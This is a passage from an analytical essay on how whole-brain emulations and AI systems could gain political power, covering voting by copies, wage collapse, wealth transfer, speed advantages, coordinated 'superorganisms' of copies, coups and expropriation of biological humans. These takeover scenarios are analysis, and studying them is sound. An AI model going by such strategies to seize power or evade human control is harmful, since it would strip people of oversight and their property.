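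### What would slow the copying down

Hardware is the most obvious limit on copying. In The Boston Globe's *robots need civil rights too* (2017), Calo asks whether an AI that can reproduce ten million versions of itself every second should get a vote for each one. At that rate it would outnumber 200 million voters in 20 seconds. But the copies would need machines and power to run. If each needed one kilowatt, which is only a guess, 200 million of them would draw 200 gigawatts, about the output of 200 large nuclear reactors. If the number of copies doubled every month, builders would have to add half of that capacity in the final month. A project of that size would be hard to hide and easy to obstruct, since it would need land, chips and grid connections.

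Copies that earn wages could pay for more hardware, as Shulman and Bostrom expect, but copies that exist only to vote could not.

Hardware limits total computation, though, and only indirectly the number of minds. Because extra copies and extra speed use the same hardware, a workforce of 200,000 emulations running at 1,000 times human speed could slow to human speed and become an electorate of 200 million within days, without new chips. In *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong forum discussion about democracy among emulations, contributors worried that people would multiply just before an election and merge again just afterwards. They suggested making new copies wait before they could vote, and one observed that parents already wait 18 years before their children can vote. A ban on deleting copies would also make such a scheme more expensive.

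The present voting age might impose that wait without any new law. Stone, in *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences*, imagines a 17-year-old AI that is a legal person, wants to become president, and makes 250 million copies of itself. Eighteen years later the copies can vote and the original, now 35, is old enough to take office. Stone thinks laws against such copying would be unconstitutional, because American courts have been hostile to laws that restrict who may have children. His example shows that a voting age only delays the result, but 18 years would give biological voters four or five presidential elections to change the Constitution.

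Legislators would also have to decide whether to measure a copy's age in calendar years or subjective years. If calendar years count, a sponsor could run the copies at a thousandth of human speed while they waited, which would cut the 18-year cost at $1 an hour from about $158,000 to about $158 per copy. If subjective years count, a copy running at 1,000 times human speed would turn 18 in under a week, but it would use as much computation as a copy that took 18 years, so it would still cost about $158,000. To make copying both slow and expensive, a legislature would have to require 18 calendar years and 18 subjective years.

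An emulation's lawyers would try to avoid the wait to reach voting age by arguing that a copy of a 40-year-old is 40, because it remembers 40 years as a citizen. This argument treats the copy as continuing the original's life, and a judge who accepted it might well conclude that the original and all her copies are one citizen with one vote. If each copy is instead a new person, it has a better claim to its own vote, but it is zero years old and needs its own claim to citizenship. To take over quickly, emulations would have to persuade a court that a copy keeps the original's age and citizenship but counts as a separate voter. That is not strictly a contradiction, since one life might branch into two, but it would be hard to persuade a judge of it.

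Residence rules would probably be less effective. They usually require voters to have lived in a place for some weeks and to intend to stay, and a copy in a local data centre might honestly meet both conditions. A government could require voters to have a physical home, but this would also exclude emulations who had lived in the district before they were scanned.

Creating voters by copying differs from having children mostly in speed and control. Children often share their parents' politics, but a movement that wanted to win by having babies would have to persuade thousands of couples, pay to raise the children, wait 18 years for each vote and hope that the children still agreed. A population that doubled every 30 years would need more than five centuries for the 17.6 doublings in the example, which would give opponents generations to win some of the children over. With copying, one sponsor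 can decide alone and get adults immediately. A contributor to *Ideas wanted* compared it to one ethnic group outbreeding another at 1,000 times the speed, and noted that people already kill each other over much slower demographic change. Biological voters who expected to lose might resort to violence before the election.

### Wasco County, 1984

The closest precedent is an attempt by the Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, to win control of the government of Wasco County, Oregon, by busing in voters. The group had built a commune there called Rajneeshpuram. According to Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election*, they had already taken over the small town of Antelope, and they turned to the county after losing a fight to incorporate Rajneeshpuram in late 1983. Their plan relied on Oregon's lenient registration laws, according to Archives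 West's *Rajneesh Legal Services Corporation records*.

The New Republic's *Bhagwan's Biggest Gamble* describes how, in September 1984, they began bringing in homeless people from cities across the United States, offering free travel, food and lodging with no duty to work. The Share-A-Home program, which they presented as charity, reportedly cost more than $1 million. As many as 3,500 recruits were living at the commune by mid-October, and its leaders delivered more than 3,000 voter registration cards to the county clerk. That comes to about $330 per card in 1984 dollars, somewhat less than the $480 in the illustrative table.

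Even if every recruit had voted, the plan might have failed. The county had roughly 12,000 other registered voters, and at least half of them could be expected to actively oppose the takeover, according to Redmond Spokesman's *Rajneesh occupation of Central Oregon*. Rajneeshpuram had about 1,700 residents before the buses came, so with the recruits the movement could have cast about 5,000 votes at most. Some of its leaders therefore poisoned local people with salmonella, hoping to make them too ill to vote. More than 700 restaurant customers in The Dalles fell ill in September, and about 45 went to hospital.

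The movement's opponents also tried to bring in voters from outside the county. Associated Press' *Rajneesh foes sustain efforts* (1984) reported that one organiser wanted several thousand people from around Oregon to register there, although state officials warned that this was illegal. Sponsors of emulations could start the same kind of contest, and the election might then depend on which side had made more copies.

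Officials ended it by refusing to register people automatically. On 10 October the county clerk halted registration because of "the probability of voter fraud", and Norma Paulus, Oregon's secretary of state, required every new applicant to attend a hearing. The Oregon Daily Emerald (1984) reported that she meant to prevent fraud by both sides. Officials at the hearings checked, among other things, whether applicants had met Oregon's 20-day residence requirement. The Rajneeshees asked a federal court to block the procedure, but the judge ruled for the state, according to Cult Education Institute's *A Strange but True Tale of Voter Fraud and Bioterrorism*. At the first hearing, officials accepted 14 of about 200 applicants. Nobody from the commune came to the second. Only 249 residents of Rajneeshpuram voted in November, and almost none voted in the county races.

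The recruits had been a problem for the plan from the start. After one of the commune's leaders berated them at a mass meeting on 21 September, 225 of them crowded into the nearest bus depot to leave. Some later said the commune had withheld food and bedding from people who refused to register, and one claimed he had been beaten. A sponsor who copied a single devoted follower would expect much less trouble from the copies.

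At the hearings, Wasco's officials could reject the newcomers because many probably weren't genuine residents. Emulations with full legal rights and a settled place in a local data centre might pass the same test. But at 200 applicants a session, a million copies would need 5,000 sessions, so requiring every new voter to appear before an official would delay a copied electorate even if every applicant qualified.

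Oregon kept a rule that closes voter registration three weeks before an election, which Bend Bulletin's *Oregon election law’s Rajneeshee hangover* traces to the Rajneeshee affair. A sponsor of emulations could get around such a cutoff by making the copies a month earlier. In 1984, the clerk ordered a halt to registration 34 days after the Share-A-Home program was announced. That was fast enough to stop voters brought in by bus, but a population of emulations that doubled every month would have more than doubled in that time.

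## How wages, property and public money could shift power

Emulations could gain political power without voting if they became rich enough to influence voters. But most would probably be poor, because cheap copying, which could give them enough votes to win elections, would also lower their wages. Whether wealth moved to emulations would depend on who owned the hardware, the companies and the emulations' skills.

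### How copying lowers wages

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an emulated contract lawyer who hears that someone will pay to make a copy of her. The copy would start with no job or savings but could earn a lawyer's wage, so she agrees if she thinks its life would be worth living. If wages are high enough, the copy can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and slightly lowers their wage. Copying continues until the wage reaches the lowest income she would accept for another copy.

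A few lawyers willing to be copied and to work for less are enough to lower wages across the profession, as long as they can't conspire to keep wages up. Other lawyers, biological or emulated, then have to match their price or leave. Hanson expects the same in trades that no emulation has learned yet, because an investor can lend a copy the money for training. He thinks cleaners would keep their jobs longer than programmers, since early emulations would lack good bodies.

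Hanson's formula for the resulting wage, quoted in Gizmodo, adds the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. If training costs $1 million and a firm runs a million copies, each copy has to earn back only $1 of that cost. The wage is then a subsistence wage, covering little more than the hardware and energy the copy needs to run.

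Whether a human could live on that wage depends on the price of hardware. An emulation that cost $100 an hour to run would undercut only the best-paid professionals. At $1 an hour it would need $24 a day, which is poverty in a rich country. At one cent an hour it would need 24 cents a day, which is too little to feed a person. Shulman and Bostrom add that the wage could also become too low to support obsolete digital minds, so the first emulations might lose their jobs to later ones.

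Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains that human wages have had a floor until now because workers die when wages fall below what they need to live, which makes labour scarce and raises wages again. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace people in every task, including physical work. An emulation with a good robot body would fit this definition. Such workers would remove the floor, because wages could keep falling until they no longer covered the energy needed to run them. Barnett also answers the common reply that people would keep a comparative advantage in some task, meaning one at which they are least bad relative to the machines. He argues that the job this advantage may guarantee them could still pay too little to buy food.

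How far wages fall depends on what else grows. In Barnett's model, extra workers produce less and less unless capital, land and technology keep up with them. As an illustration, suppose that 1% more labour raises output by 0.6%, 1% more capital raises it by 0.3%, and 1% more land raises it by 0.1%. If the workforce then grows 1,000-fold on a fixed amount of land:

| What grows | Effect on the wage |
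|---|---|
| Workers only | Falls by 94% |
| Workers and capital, both 1,000-fold | Falls by 50% |
| The same, and technology doubles output from given inputs | Stays about the same |

So wages don't have to collapse when the number of workers explodes, if factories and inventions keep pace. Barnett thinks wages might well rise for years after AGI arrives, and that the lasting fall would come when technology neared its physical limits and land and energy ran short. He guesses that the chance of human wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

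In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages start falling sooner because computers get cheaper. Once machines can do human jobs, investors keep building them until a worker earns no more than a machine costs to own. After that, human wages fall with the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, a wage of $50 an hour drops to about $1.60 in a decade, while total output in his example grows about 90-fold. The model's one exception is work that customers want only from a human. If such work kept even 5% of total output, human wages would rise with the economy.

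### Living on capital

People who own part of that growing output don't need a wage. In Hanson's model, income per human can rise rapidly while wages collapse, if humans keep a constant share of the capital. In his 1994 article, copies borrow to buy their hardware and spend much of their pay repaying the loans, so anyone with shares in the lenders gets richer without working.

Hanson and the economist Bryan Caplan disagree about much else, but Caplan summarised their common view on Econlib as a future in which humans and machines both earn only subsistence wages, while humans consume far more because they also own land, capital and robots. Bostrom has been gloomier. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post on his book *Superintelligence*, quotes his picture of most humans as "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". The post replies that this isn't very likely, since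 humans would do well if they had some capital, kept most of it and didn't multiply too fast.

The first of those conditions already fails for many people. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no stocks in 2022. The poorer half of Americans hold about 50% of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes almost nothing to an automated economy. Humans could therefore be rich on average while very many of them had neither wages nor investments.

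Hanson foresaw some of this, warning that many people might not bother to spread their assets and would later ask politicians to fix the mistake. He thought it better to tax emulations and copies to help those who lost out than to ban them. He conceded in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. Emulations who could vote might not accept such a tax for long.

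Spreading ownership might be easier before wages fall. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend preparing with sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) and "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a stake in AI companies. Unlike a welfare payment, such a stake would also give people some say over the companies.

### Poor copies, rich clans

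If competition holds emulations' pay at digital subsistence, they can't save. The profit from their work goes to whoever owns the hardware, and at first that would be biological humans and their companies. Emulations couldn't bargain for much more, because an employer facing a strike could copy a worker who preferred to keep working. They would then be an enormous working class with less economic leverage than human workers have today, and the second premise would have to rest on their numbers or speed.

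That is probably right about the typical copy, but some emulations could grow rich, most obviously by owning their skills. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models the United Kingdom, finds that competition eliminates the ordinary return on machines once the economy has automated. The surplus that lasts is rent on the AI's intellectual property, meaning income beyond what is needed to get that property produced. An emulation's equivalent property is its own trained mind. If the lawyer owned hers and charged one cent an hour for each of a million copies working around the clock, she would collect about $88 million a year. If the company that paid for her scan owned it, the company would collect that money. Her income would also depend on enforcing her ownership, since Hanson points out that one stolen copy could become millions of illicit ones.

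Under such an arrangement, each copy is poor while the clan is rich. Hanson expects selection to favour lineages that earn the highest long-term return on all their investments, including new copies. Lineages that copy themselves because they like company become numerous for a while, but more profitable lineages eventually outcompete them. For some time, the clans with the most votes might therefore not be the ones with the most money, and the two groups might have different interests.

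Emulations with property rights could also gain power by founding companies or buying shares in them. The earliest emulations would have the best chance, because they would earn good wages before copying drove wages down. Hanson thinks copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost all jobs if later arrivals couldn't match their experience. If computing power were scarce, emulations that owned hardware would get richer, while the rest would pay higher rent for it.

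Limits on copying would help emulations more generally by keeping their wages above running costs. A clan could limit its own copying, as a software company controls its licences, or the law could limit everyone's. Biological voters who restricted copying to protect their majority would also protect their own wages, but they would make each remaining emulation richer. Hanson agreed that a minimum wage could also force pay up, though employers could move the work to a country without one.

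### A slow transfer of ownership

Even a small group of rich emulations could come to own half of all wealth by saving more than humans do. Suppose emulations start with 1% of all wealth and biological humans with 99%, and both earn 20% a year. Humans spend half of their return, so their wealth grows by 10% a year. Emulations cover their upkeep from wages and reinvest the whole return, so their wealth grows by 20%. The ratio of human to emulation wealth starts at 99 and shrinks by a factor of 1.2/1.1 each year. It reaches 1 after *t* years, when (1.2/1.1)^*t* = 99, so *t* is about 53.

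Nobody has to steal anything or lose money for this to happen. By year 53 biological humans are about 150 times as rich as when they started, and they might not feel that anything has gone wrong. The date is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Years until the shares are equal |
|---|---|
| None | 53 |
| Emulations start with 0.1% | 79 |
| A yearly tax takes 4% of emulations' capital, and the state spends it | 87 |
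| Humans spend a quarter of their return | 108 |
| Both groups earn 5% a year | 191 |

The least plausible assumption is that humans keep spending half. Someone who began with $1 million and spent $100,000 a year would be spending about $15 million a year by the end. If her spending grew more slowly than her fortune, she would save more and the transfer would slow down.

Trammell and Patel support the general direction of the example. They argue that once capital can fully replace labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who were wealthiest at the transition, or their heirs, and in particular to those among them who save most and invest for the long run. That group could include thrifty biological families as well as emulations. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) disputes their essay and identifies some of the assumptions that matter, including how easily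 machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and how much investment returns differ. The example assumes that everyone earns the same return.

The 4% tax in the table comes from Korinek and Lockwood, who ask how much of the growing capital of autonomous AI systems a society should "harvest" each year for human benefit. In a simple version of the problem, the best rate equals the rate at which humans discount the future, commonly put at around 4%. Taxing emulations at that rate would delay the point at which they and humans hold equal shares by about 34 years. Holding the shares steady would take a 10% tax, and legislators would have to justify charging it to emulations but not to humans with the same assets.

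### A basic income shared with copies

For people with no capital, the usual proposal is a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone. If a public fund paid out $10 trillion a year to 300 million people, each would get about $33,000. If 10 billion emulations were equally entitled to it, each recipient would get about $970.

That would barely cover a month's rent for a human in a rich country. An emulation that cost one cent an hour to run would need only $88 a year, so its payment would cover 11 years. Anyone who could collect the remaining $880 would have a reason to make another copy, and copying would stay profitable until about 114 billion recipients shared the fund. This is why Shulman and Bostrom call the claims of such a population "effectively insatiable". At $1 an hour, a copy would cost $8,760 a year, and copying for the payment alone would be profitable only if fewer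 than about 1.1 billion recipients shared the fund.

Unequal payments don't solve the problem if the state tries to equalise benefits. Shulman and Bostrom note that the money would then go to digital minds with low living costs, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day could keep one of them alive for a year.

Working emulations would also add to the wealth available to share. The fund would have to pay out about $343 trillion, or 34 times as much, to give all 10.3 billion recipients $33,000 each. If the fund grew in step with an economy that doubled every month, it would reach that level in about five months. At today's growth rate, it would take more than 75 years. In either case, making more copies of emulations could use up the gain.

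A legislature could limit public payments to biological humans, which would treat equal minds unequally. It could require anyone who makes a copy to post a bond to cover the copy's needs, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest for a world in which humans could reproduce at will. A contributor to the discussion under *Superintelligence 18* proposed giving each lineage of copies one basic income, however many members it had. With 300 million humans and 1,000 lineages, this would barely reduce each human's payment. But most copies would receive almost nothing, and they could change the rule if they had the vote.

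### How money becomes influence

In another Econlib post, Caplan objected to Hanson's description of biological humans as marginalised. He wrote that if humans owned 90% of the world's assets, they would be "ultimately in charge" even if none of them ever ran a company, and emulations would dominate them no more than employees dominate shareholders. Hanson replied in the comments that one should consider how much control stockholders actually have over public firms.

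Hanson has a point. Shareholders can replace a board, but thousands of small ones rarely organise to do it, and they depend on managers for information. If the managers were emulations, human owners could keep collecting dividends while knowing less and less about the business. Ownership would then protect their income better than their control over the company. Emulations who owned shares in companies that humans managed would face the same limits.

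Funding political campaigns takes much less wealth than owning the economy. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling in 2010, American companies have been allowed to spend unlimited amounts on independent political advertising. An emulation with property rights but no vote could found a company and spend money through it in the same way. One per cent of American household wealth is more than a trillion dollars, many times the cost of any election, so emulations could outspend everyone else decades before they owned half the economy.

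Still, money doesn't reliably win elections. Rival donors spend too, and advertising would be unlikely to persuade a biological majority to give up its pensions. Money would have more influence on issues that few voters follow, such as the tax treatment of data centres or the definition of a copy. Some of these rules could determine how fast emulations gain wealth and votes.

Emulations that owned essential services, such as the electricity grid or the payment system, could threaten to shut them down unless the government met their demands. Governments have dealt with private owners by regulating them or taking over the company, which works when somebody else can do the job. Seizing the grid's facilities would achieve little if nobody but emulations knew how to run it. Humans who controlled the emulations' hardware could also make threats, so the outcome would depend on which side could hold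 out longer.

### Governments that live on emulations' taxes

Governments today raise much of their money by taxing people's wages. Korinek and Lockwood show that as labour's share of income approaches zero, the maximum revenue from taxing labour also approaches zero as a share of output. Taxes on human consumption can replace that revenue for a time. If AI systems then use most resources for their own purposes, those taxes also fail to raise enough revenue, and the state has to tax the systems' capital directly.

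The problem could begin well before full automation. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the 27 countries of the European Union, which tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises the value of output by 12% but moves income towards capital. Automating public services faster cuts their cost but increases the pressure on budgets in all but two countries, because governments lose more in tax revenue than they save. The model assumes full employment, so it probably understates the problem.

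Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments support education and innovation partly because they depend on taxes from productive citizens. If AI produced most economic output, they argue, a government would have less reason to invest in its citizens, and democracy would lose one of its main supports. They compare this with rentier states, which rely on income from resources such as oil.

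*Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI by the amount of data it processes, makes the same comparison with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and have generous public spending. They illustrate a different danger, that a government can keep people comfortable without letting them choose it. Norway, by contrast, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The comparison therefore gives some reason to worry about countries with weak institutions, but less reason to expect that the government of an established democracy would start ignoring its voters.

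Emulations with legal rights also differ from oil in that they can make demands. Oil revenue makes rulers less dependent on their citizens, but a government funded by taxes on emulations would need their cooperation and would be wary of passing laws that its largest taxpayers hated. If other people owned the emulations' hardware and skills, those owners would pay most of the tax and have most of the influence.

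Retired people pay little tax on wages, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. Biological humans could keep similar power as long as they remained a majority of the electorate. The analogy is imperfect, because pensioners have working children who also vote and who expect to grow old. But it suggests that depending on emulations' taxes would be much more dangerous for biological humans if emulations were also a majority of voters.

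An emulation could move abroad over a data link in an afternoon and take its taxable income with it, so emulations could put pressure on a state by threatening to leave. A tax on computing hardware would weaken that threat because data centres have to stay where they are, although their owners could build the next one in another country. Korinek and Lockwood regard such taxes as harmful while humans are still the main consumers, because they discourage investment, but as appropriate once AI systems dominate the economy.

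## Speed, unity among copies and control of hardware

Emulations could gain power without being a majority or especially rich if they ran much faster than biological humans, or if copies acted together more reliably than any human group does. Both advantages depend on computers, which other people might control.

### What speed adds

At 1,000 times human speed, ordinary political events last a very long time:

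| Event | Calendar time | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| Pause before answering a question | 10 seconds | Nearly 3 hours |
| Televised debate | 90 minutes | 2 months |
| Election campaign | 30 days | 82 years |
| Term of office | 4 years | 4,000 years |

A staff of 1,000 emulations at human speed would have much of the advantage of a single emulation running 1,000 times as fast, and would need about the same hardware. If a letter takes half an hour to write and each mind works a third of the time, either arrangement produces 16,000 personal letters to voters in a day.

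Speed gives an advantage in work that must be done in sequence. Suppose several parties need 50 week-long rounds of talks to agree on a coalition. Extra staff don't help much, because each round responds to the one before. Emulations running 1,000 times as fast as humans would finish in under nine hours, so they could negotiate for almost a subjective year while biological voters slept. If a parliament closed a tax loophole on Monday, emulated tax lawyers would have more than five subjective years to find another by Wednesday. If the parliament took six months to respond, the lawyers would have 500 subjective years.

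Speed is less of an advantage in campaigns aimed at biological voters. A campaign run by fast emulations could answer every criticism within seconds and drop a failing slogan before its rivals had met to discuss it, but as long as most voters are biological, it would have to persuade them at human speed. Rival candidates could also hire fast emulations, but a biological candidate who couldn't follow what her staff were doing would give up some control of her campaign. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that personal AI assistants could help people evaluate arguments made by other AIs, though they concede that people would find it hard to verify that an adviser was trustworthy.

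Speed would matter more once fast emulations held office. Hanson expects emulations to retire after about a subjective century, so a post held by ministers running at 1,000 times human speed would go through about 40 careers in a four-year term. A minister who promised to protect pensions would retire about five weeks later, and voters would have nobody to hold responsible. Ministers could run at human speed instead. An article in Gizmodo raises the question of whether emulations should have "time-rate rights", including a right to run in real time to deal properly with non-digital society. But a minister at human speed would rely on fast officials, who would have two subjective months to prepare during each 90-minute meeting.

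Speed alone gives emulations influence over details and timing, but not the power to overrule a biological majority. Speed becomes more dangerous when biological humans rely on fast minds to keep behaving well.

### A small risk repeated many times

When Hanson compares biological humans with pensioners, he assumes that emulations would want to protect the legal and financial systems the two groups share. In *The Age of Em*, he gives another reason to expect restraint: many emulations might have direct social ties to biological humans.

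Caplan objected in a review on Econlib (2016) that emulations would have to leave human property alone for many generations, because they would experience millennia in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he wrote, the chance per human year would be around 40%. His figure implies about 100 generations a year, since 1 − 0.995^100 is about 39%.

Fitting 100 generations of 30 years each into a calendar year takes a speed of about 3,000 times human speed. The result changes greatly with speed, even if the risk per generation stays at 0.5%:

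| Speed | Generations per calendar year | Risk in one year | Risk in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.3 | 0.2% | 8% |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 1.7% | 57% |
| 1,000 times | 33 | 15% | Over 99% |
| 3,000 times | 100 | 39% | Over 99% |

Caplan's 0.5% is an illustration, and nobody has data on the real figure. His argument is strong because the risk compounds. At 1,000 times human speed, the risk over 50 years stays below 1% only if the risk per generation is below about one in 166,000. Bostrom and Shulman make the same point about wars, revolutions and expropriations in general. If these happened at their historical rate, but on digital timescales, a biological human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. They conclude that human security would require "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections".

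Slower emulations would give people more time to build such protections. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because the slower processors of the time would make its effects more gradual.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", which is quite different from telling people not to worry. He added that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two his scenario covers. Caplan responded in another post on Econlib that his own argument implied biological humans were likely to be wiped out within a year, and asked Hanson where it went wrong.

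Caplan overstated his own result, since a 39% chance is less than half and people can lose their property without losing their lives. But Hanson's reply is not very reassuring either, because Caplan's assumptions give a 63% chance of expropriation over two years and a higher chance over longer periods.

### Is the risk constant and independent?

Caplan's calculation assumes that the risk is independent and constant across generations. In an assessment on Econlib, however, he predicted that the risk would rise, because emulations would develop a separate identity and separate social networks within a few generations. Creators' *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?* describes a 2016 debate with Hanson in which Caplan allowed that the first five generations might keep humans around out of "residual gratitude". Five safe generations would barely change the result. If the risk were zero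 for those five and 0.5% for each of the next 95, the total would be 38%.

The risk could also fall. Property rules that have survived for a thousand subjective years might be harder to overturn than new ones, because more contracts and habits depend on them. If the risk per generation started at 0.5% and halved every 20 generations, the total risk would be about 18% after 100 generations and would hardly rise after that. Whether institutions get stronger or weaker with age therefore matters more than the starting figure.

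The assumption that each generation's risk is independent of the others is at least as doubtful. Suppose there is a 95% chance that emulations would never expropriate anyone, and a 5% chance that they have a 10% risk of doing so in each generation. The first generation's risk is again 0.5%, as in Caplan's example. But the total risk over 100 generations is only about 5%, because repetition adds no risk if emulations would never expropriate anyone. On this view, a few peaceful generations would be evidence that later ones will be peaceful too.

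Copying also makes it less clear what counts as a generation. An employer could keep running new copies of an emulation saved last month, and each copy would remember having lunch with her biological sister a few days before the scan. The social ties that Hanson relies on would then fade much more slowly than Caplan assumes, if recent copies made the decisions rather than thousand-year-old institutions staffed by strangers.

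These objections weaken the 39% figure, but they don't show that the risk is small. Any part of the risk that repeats still compounds, and at high speeds even a small part adds up within a human lifetime.

### Breeding emulations for obedience

Caplan doubts that emulations would revolt. He thinks people would choose humble workaholics to emulate, and that the emulations would be psychologically robot-like. On his blog, Bet On It, he compares them to farm animals bred for docility. In the debate, he pointed out that people had already turned fierce wolves into lovable dogs.

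Hanson accepts that emulations might be somewhat more submissive than today's workers, but thinks they would remain recognisably human. He expects most of them to descend from the few hundred most productive people alive, who are creative and take initiative. After reading about the economics of slavery, he wrote in *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias that he still couldn't find a rationale for Caplan's claim that emulations would all be docile slaves.

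A bigger problem is that Caplan, as quoted in Hanson's post, assumes humans control which brains they copy and the circumstances in which the copies wake up. Emulations with full legal rights, including the right to reproduce, would make those choices themselves. Employers could still favour obedient applicants, but an ambitious emulation could pay for her own copies and run for office.

Docility wouldn't make emulations politically harmless either, because a docile emulation obeys whoever gives it orders. An employer with a million obedient copies would be a serious threat to everyone else.

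### Why copies might act as one

Most political movements struggle because their members disagree about aims, don't know whether others will turn up, and worry about what will happen to them personally. Copies might solve each of these problems more easily.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. To build one, an organiser would save an emulation with suitable loyalties, then put copies through psychological tests and staged situations and observe their software directly. She could then run as many copies of the approved version as she needed. The copies would normally diverge as their experiences differed, so each would consent to be deleted after a short period of work and replaced by a fresh copy from the same saved version.

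Copies could also predict one another. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a population of identically motivated agents would provide a lot of data on how its members behave. This predictability could especially help a conspiracy. An officer who wants to overthrow a government usually hesitates because she will go to prison if she acts and her colleagues don't. If her colleagues are recent copies of her, she can make a good guess at their decision from her own.

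Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would lead them to accept deletion. Someone who regards her copies as herself might see deleting one and replacing it with a copy made the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. Others might accept deletion even if they think it is death. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

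Such groups would be difficult to deter. Criminal law deters largely through fear of personal punishment, and prison is little threat to a copy that expects to exist for only a few days. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that governments might have to direct penalties at the group's goals or at whoever created it. They add that a group spread across several countries could survive the actions of any one state.

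According to Shulman, competition could produce superorganisms without any political plan. A firm could save an emulation at its most alert, copy it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. He estimates that this might increase output severalfold on tasks shorter than about an hour. When most emulations earn only enough to keep running, even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for hardware. Lineages whose members accept deletion could therefore come to make up most emulations, at least in an unregulated market.

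A superorganism could staff an army, a civil service and a police force with billions of copies that share the same politics. Shulman notes that a government staffed this way could assign a watcher to each of the other residents. He thinks it could use this power to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state, so unity among copies could protect biological humans as well as threaten them.

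In Shulman's most alarming example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's own population. That loss would be catastrophic for ordinary people, but a superorganism could use the spoils to build new hardware and replace the lost copies, so the threat of retaliation would not deter it. Shulman doesn't examine the assumption that the surviving tenth could still build hardware in a ruined country.

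### Why copies might split

Hanson disputed most of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that in both biology and human organisations, strong loyalty and shared values are common in small groups but much weaker in large ones. Teams, for example, are more united than firms, and firms more than nations. He also argued that identical values don't guarantee good coordination, and that people with different values often coordinate well through property rights, contracts and trade. An emulation could, for instance, agree before copying that each copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

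Hanson also thought that constantly returning to one saved version would be inefficient. Copies that work at different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. A firm that relied on one all-purpose version would lose to firms that used the best specialist for each job. He concluded that emulations might form somewhat larger organisations than humans do, but saw no reason to expect one to rule a civilisation.

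This is a good reply to the claim that superorganisms would take over the whole economy. It is less reassuring about politics, because a group doesn't need to include everyone to seize power. Hanson agreed that workers in a given range of tasks would all be copies of the same highly trained emulation, and that this would help them coordinate a bit better. That small advantage might be enough for a coup if the copies police a capital city or run the electricity grid. A coup also needs unity for only a few days, so the long-run disadvantages that Hanson describes might not prevent it.

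Human desires are a more basic obstacle to unity among copies. Bostrom and Shulman's point about copying motives applies to "non-indexical" goals, which don't refer to the person who has them. Copies of someone who wants lower taxes can work together to get them, but if she wants to be president, her copies are rivals for the same job. Most people have both kinds of goals, so a clan might vote together on tax policy while its members fought one another over money, marriages and promotions.

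Speed would tend to make copies diverge. Two copies running at 1,000 times human speed would have lived separately for nearly three subjective years after one calendar day, and for about 80 after a month. They could avoid this by resetting every few subjective hours, but then they would forget nearly everything they had just learned. Emulations therefore have to trade off unity against the benefits of long subjective experience.

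Legal rights also make resetting harder. A copy with the right to liberty could change its mind at the last minute and refuse deletion, and a law against killing emulations might prohibit deletion even if the copy consented. Shulman's groups would work best in a country where copies had few individual rights, or where courts treated a whole clan as one person.

Identical copies also share the same weaknesses. Bostrom and Shulman note that an attacker could experiment on exact copies of a digital mind to find its psychological vulnerabilities, then use the same attack on every other copy. An opponent who found an argument, bribe or threat that worked on one copy could use it on the rest the same day.

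### Unusually committed minds

A small group might also gain influence by caring far more about its cause than anyone else does. Digital minds could have psychologies outside the range seen in humans so far, and could be more committed to an ideology than any human has ever been. This might make them unusually good at founding and sustaining movements, especially those that judge leaders by the purity of their motives.

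The first emulations would be no more devoted to a cause than humans can be, because each would copy a real person. But some people would die for a cause, and one of them could be copied a million times. Later emulations might be more devoted than any human. Shulman describes trying different methods of education on thousands or millions of copies, changing the software to mimic drugs or brain surgery, and keeping only the versions that perform best. He is writing about productivity, but a movement could select for devotion in the same way.

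Human movements often lose intensity when their founders die and the next generation wants a quieter life. A movement that saved a copy of its emulated founder at the height of her enthusiasm could keep running that copy for centuries. Bostrom and Shulman worry about pressure to adopt extreme loyalty to factions, which might lead each side to keep strengthening its commitment in response to the other.

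All of this is speculation, and commitment also has political disadvantages. Fanatics are often bad at compromise, and a movement of identical fanatics would have no members who understood why others disagreed. It would probably do better in a divided society with weak institutions than in one where it needed allies.

### Who controls the computers

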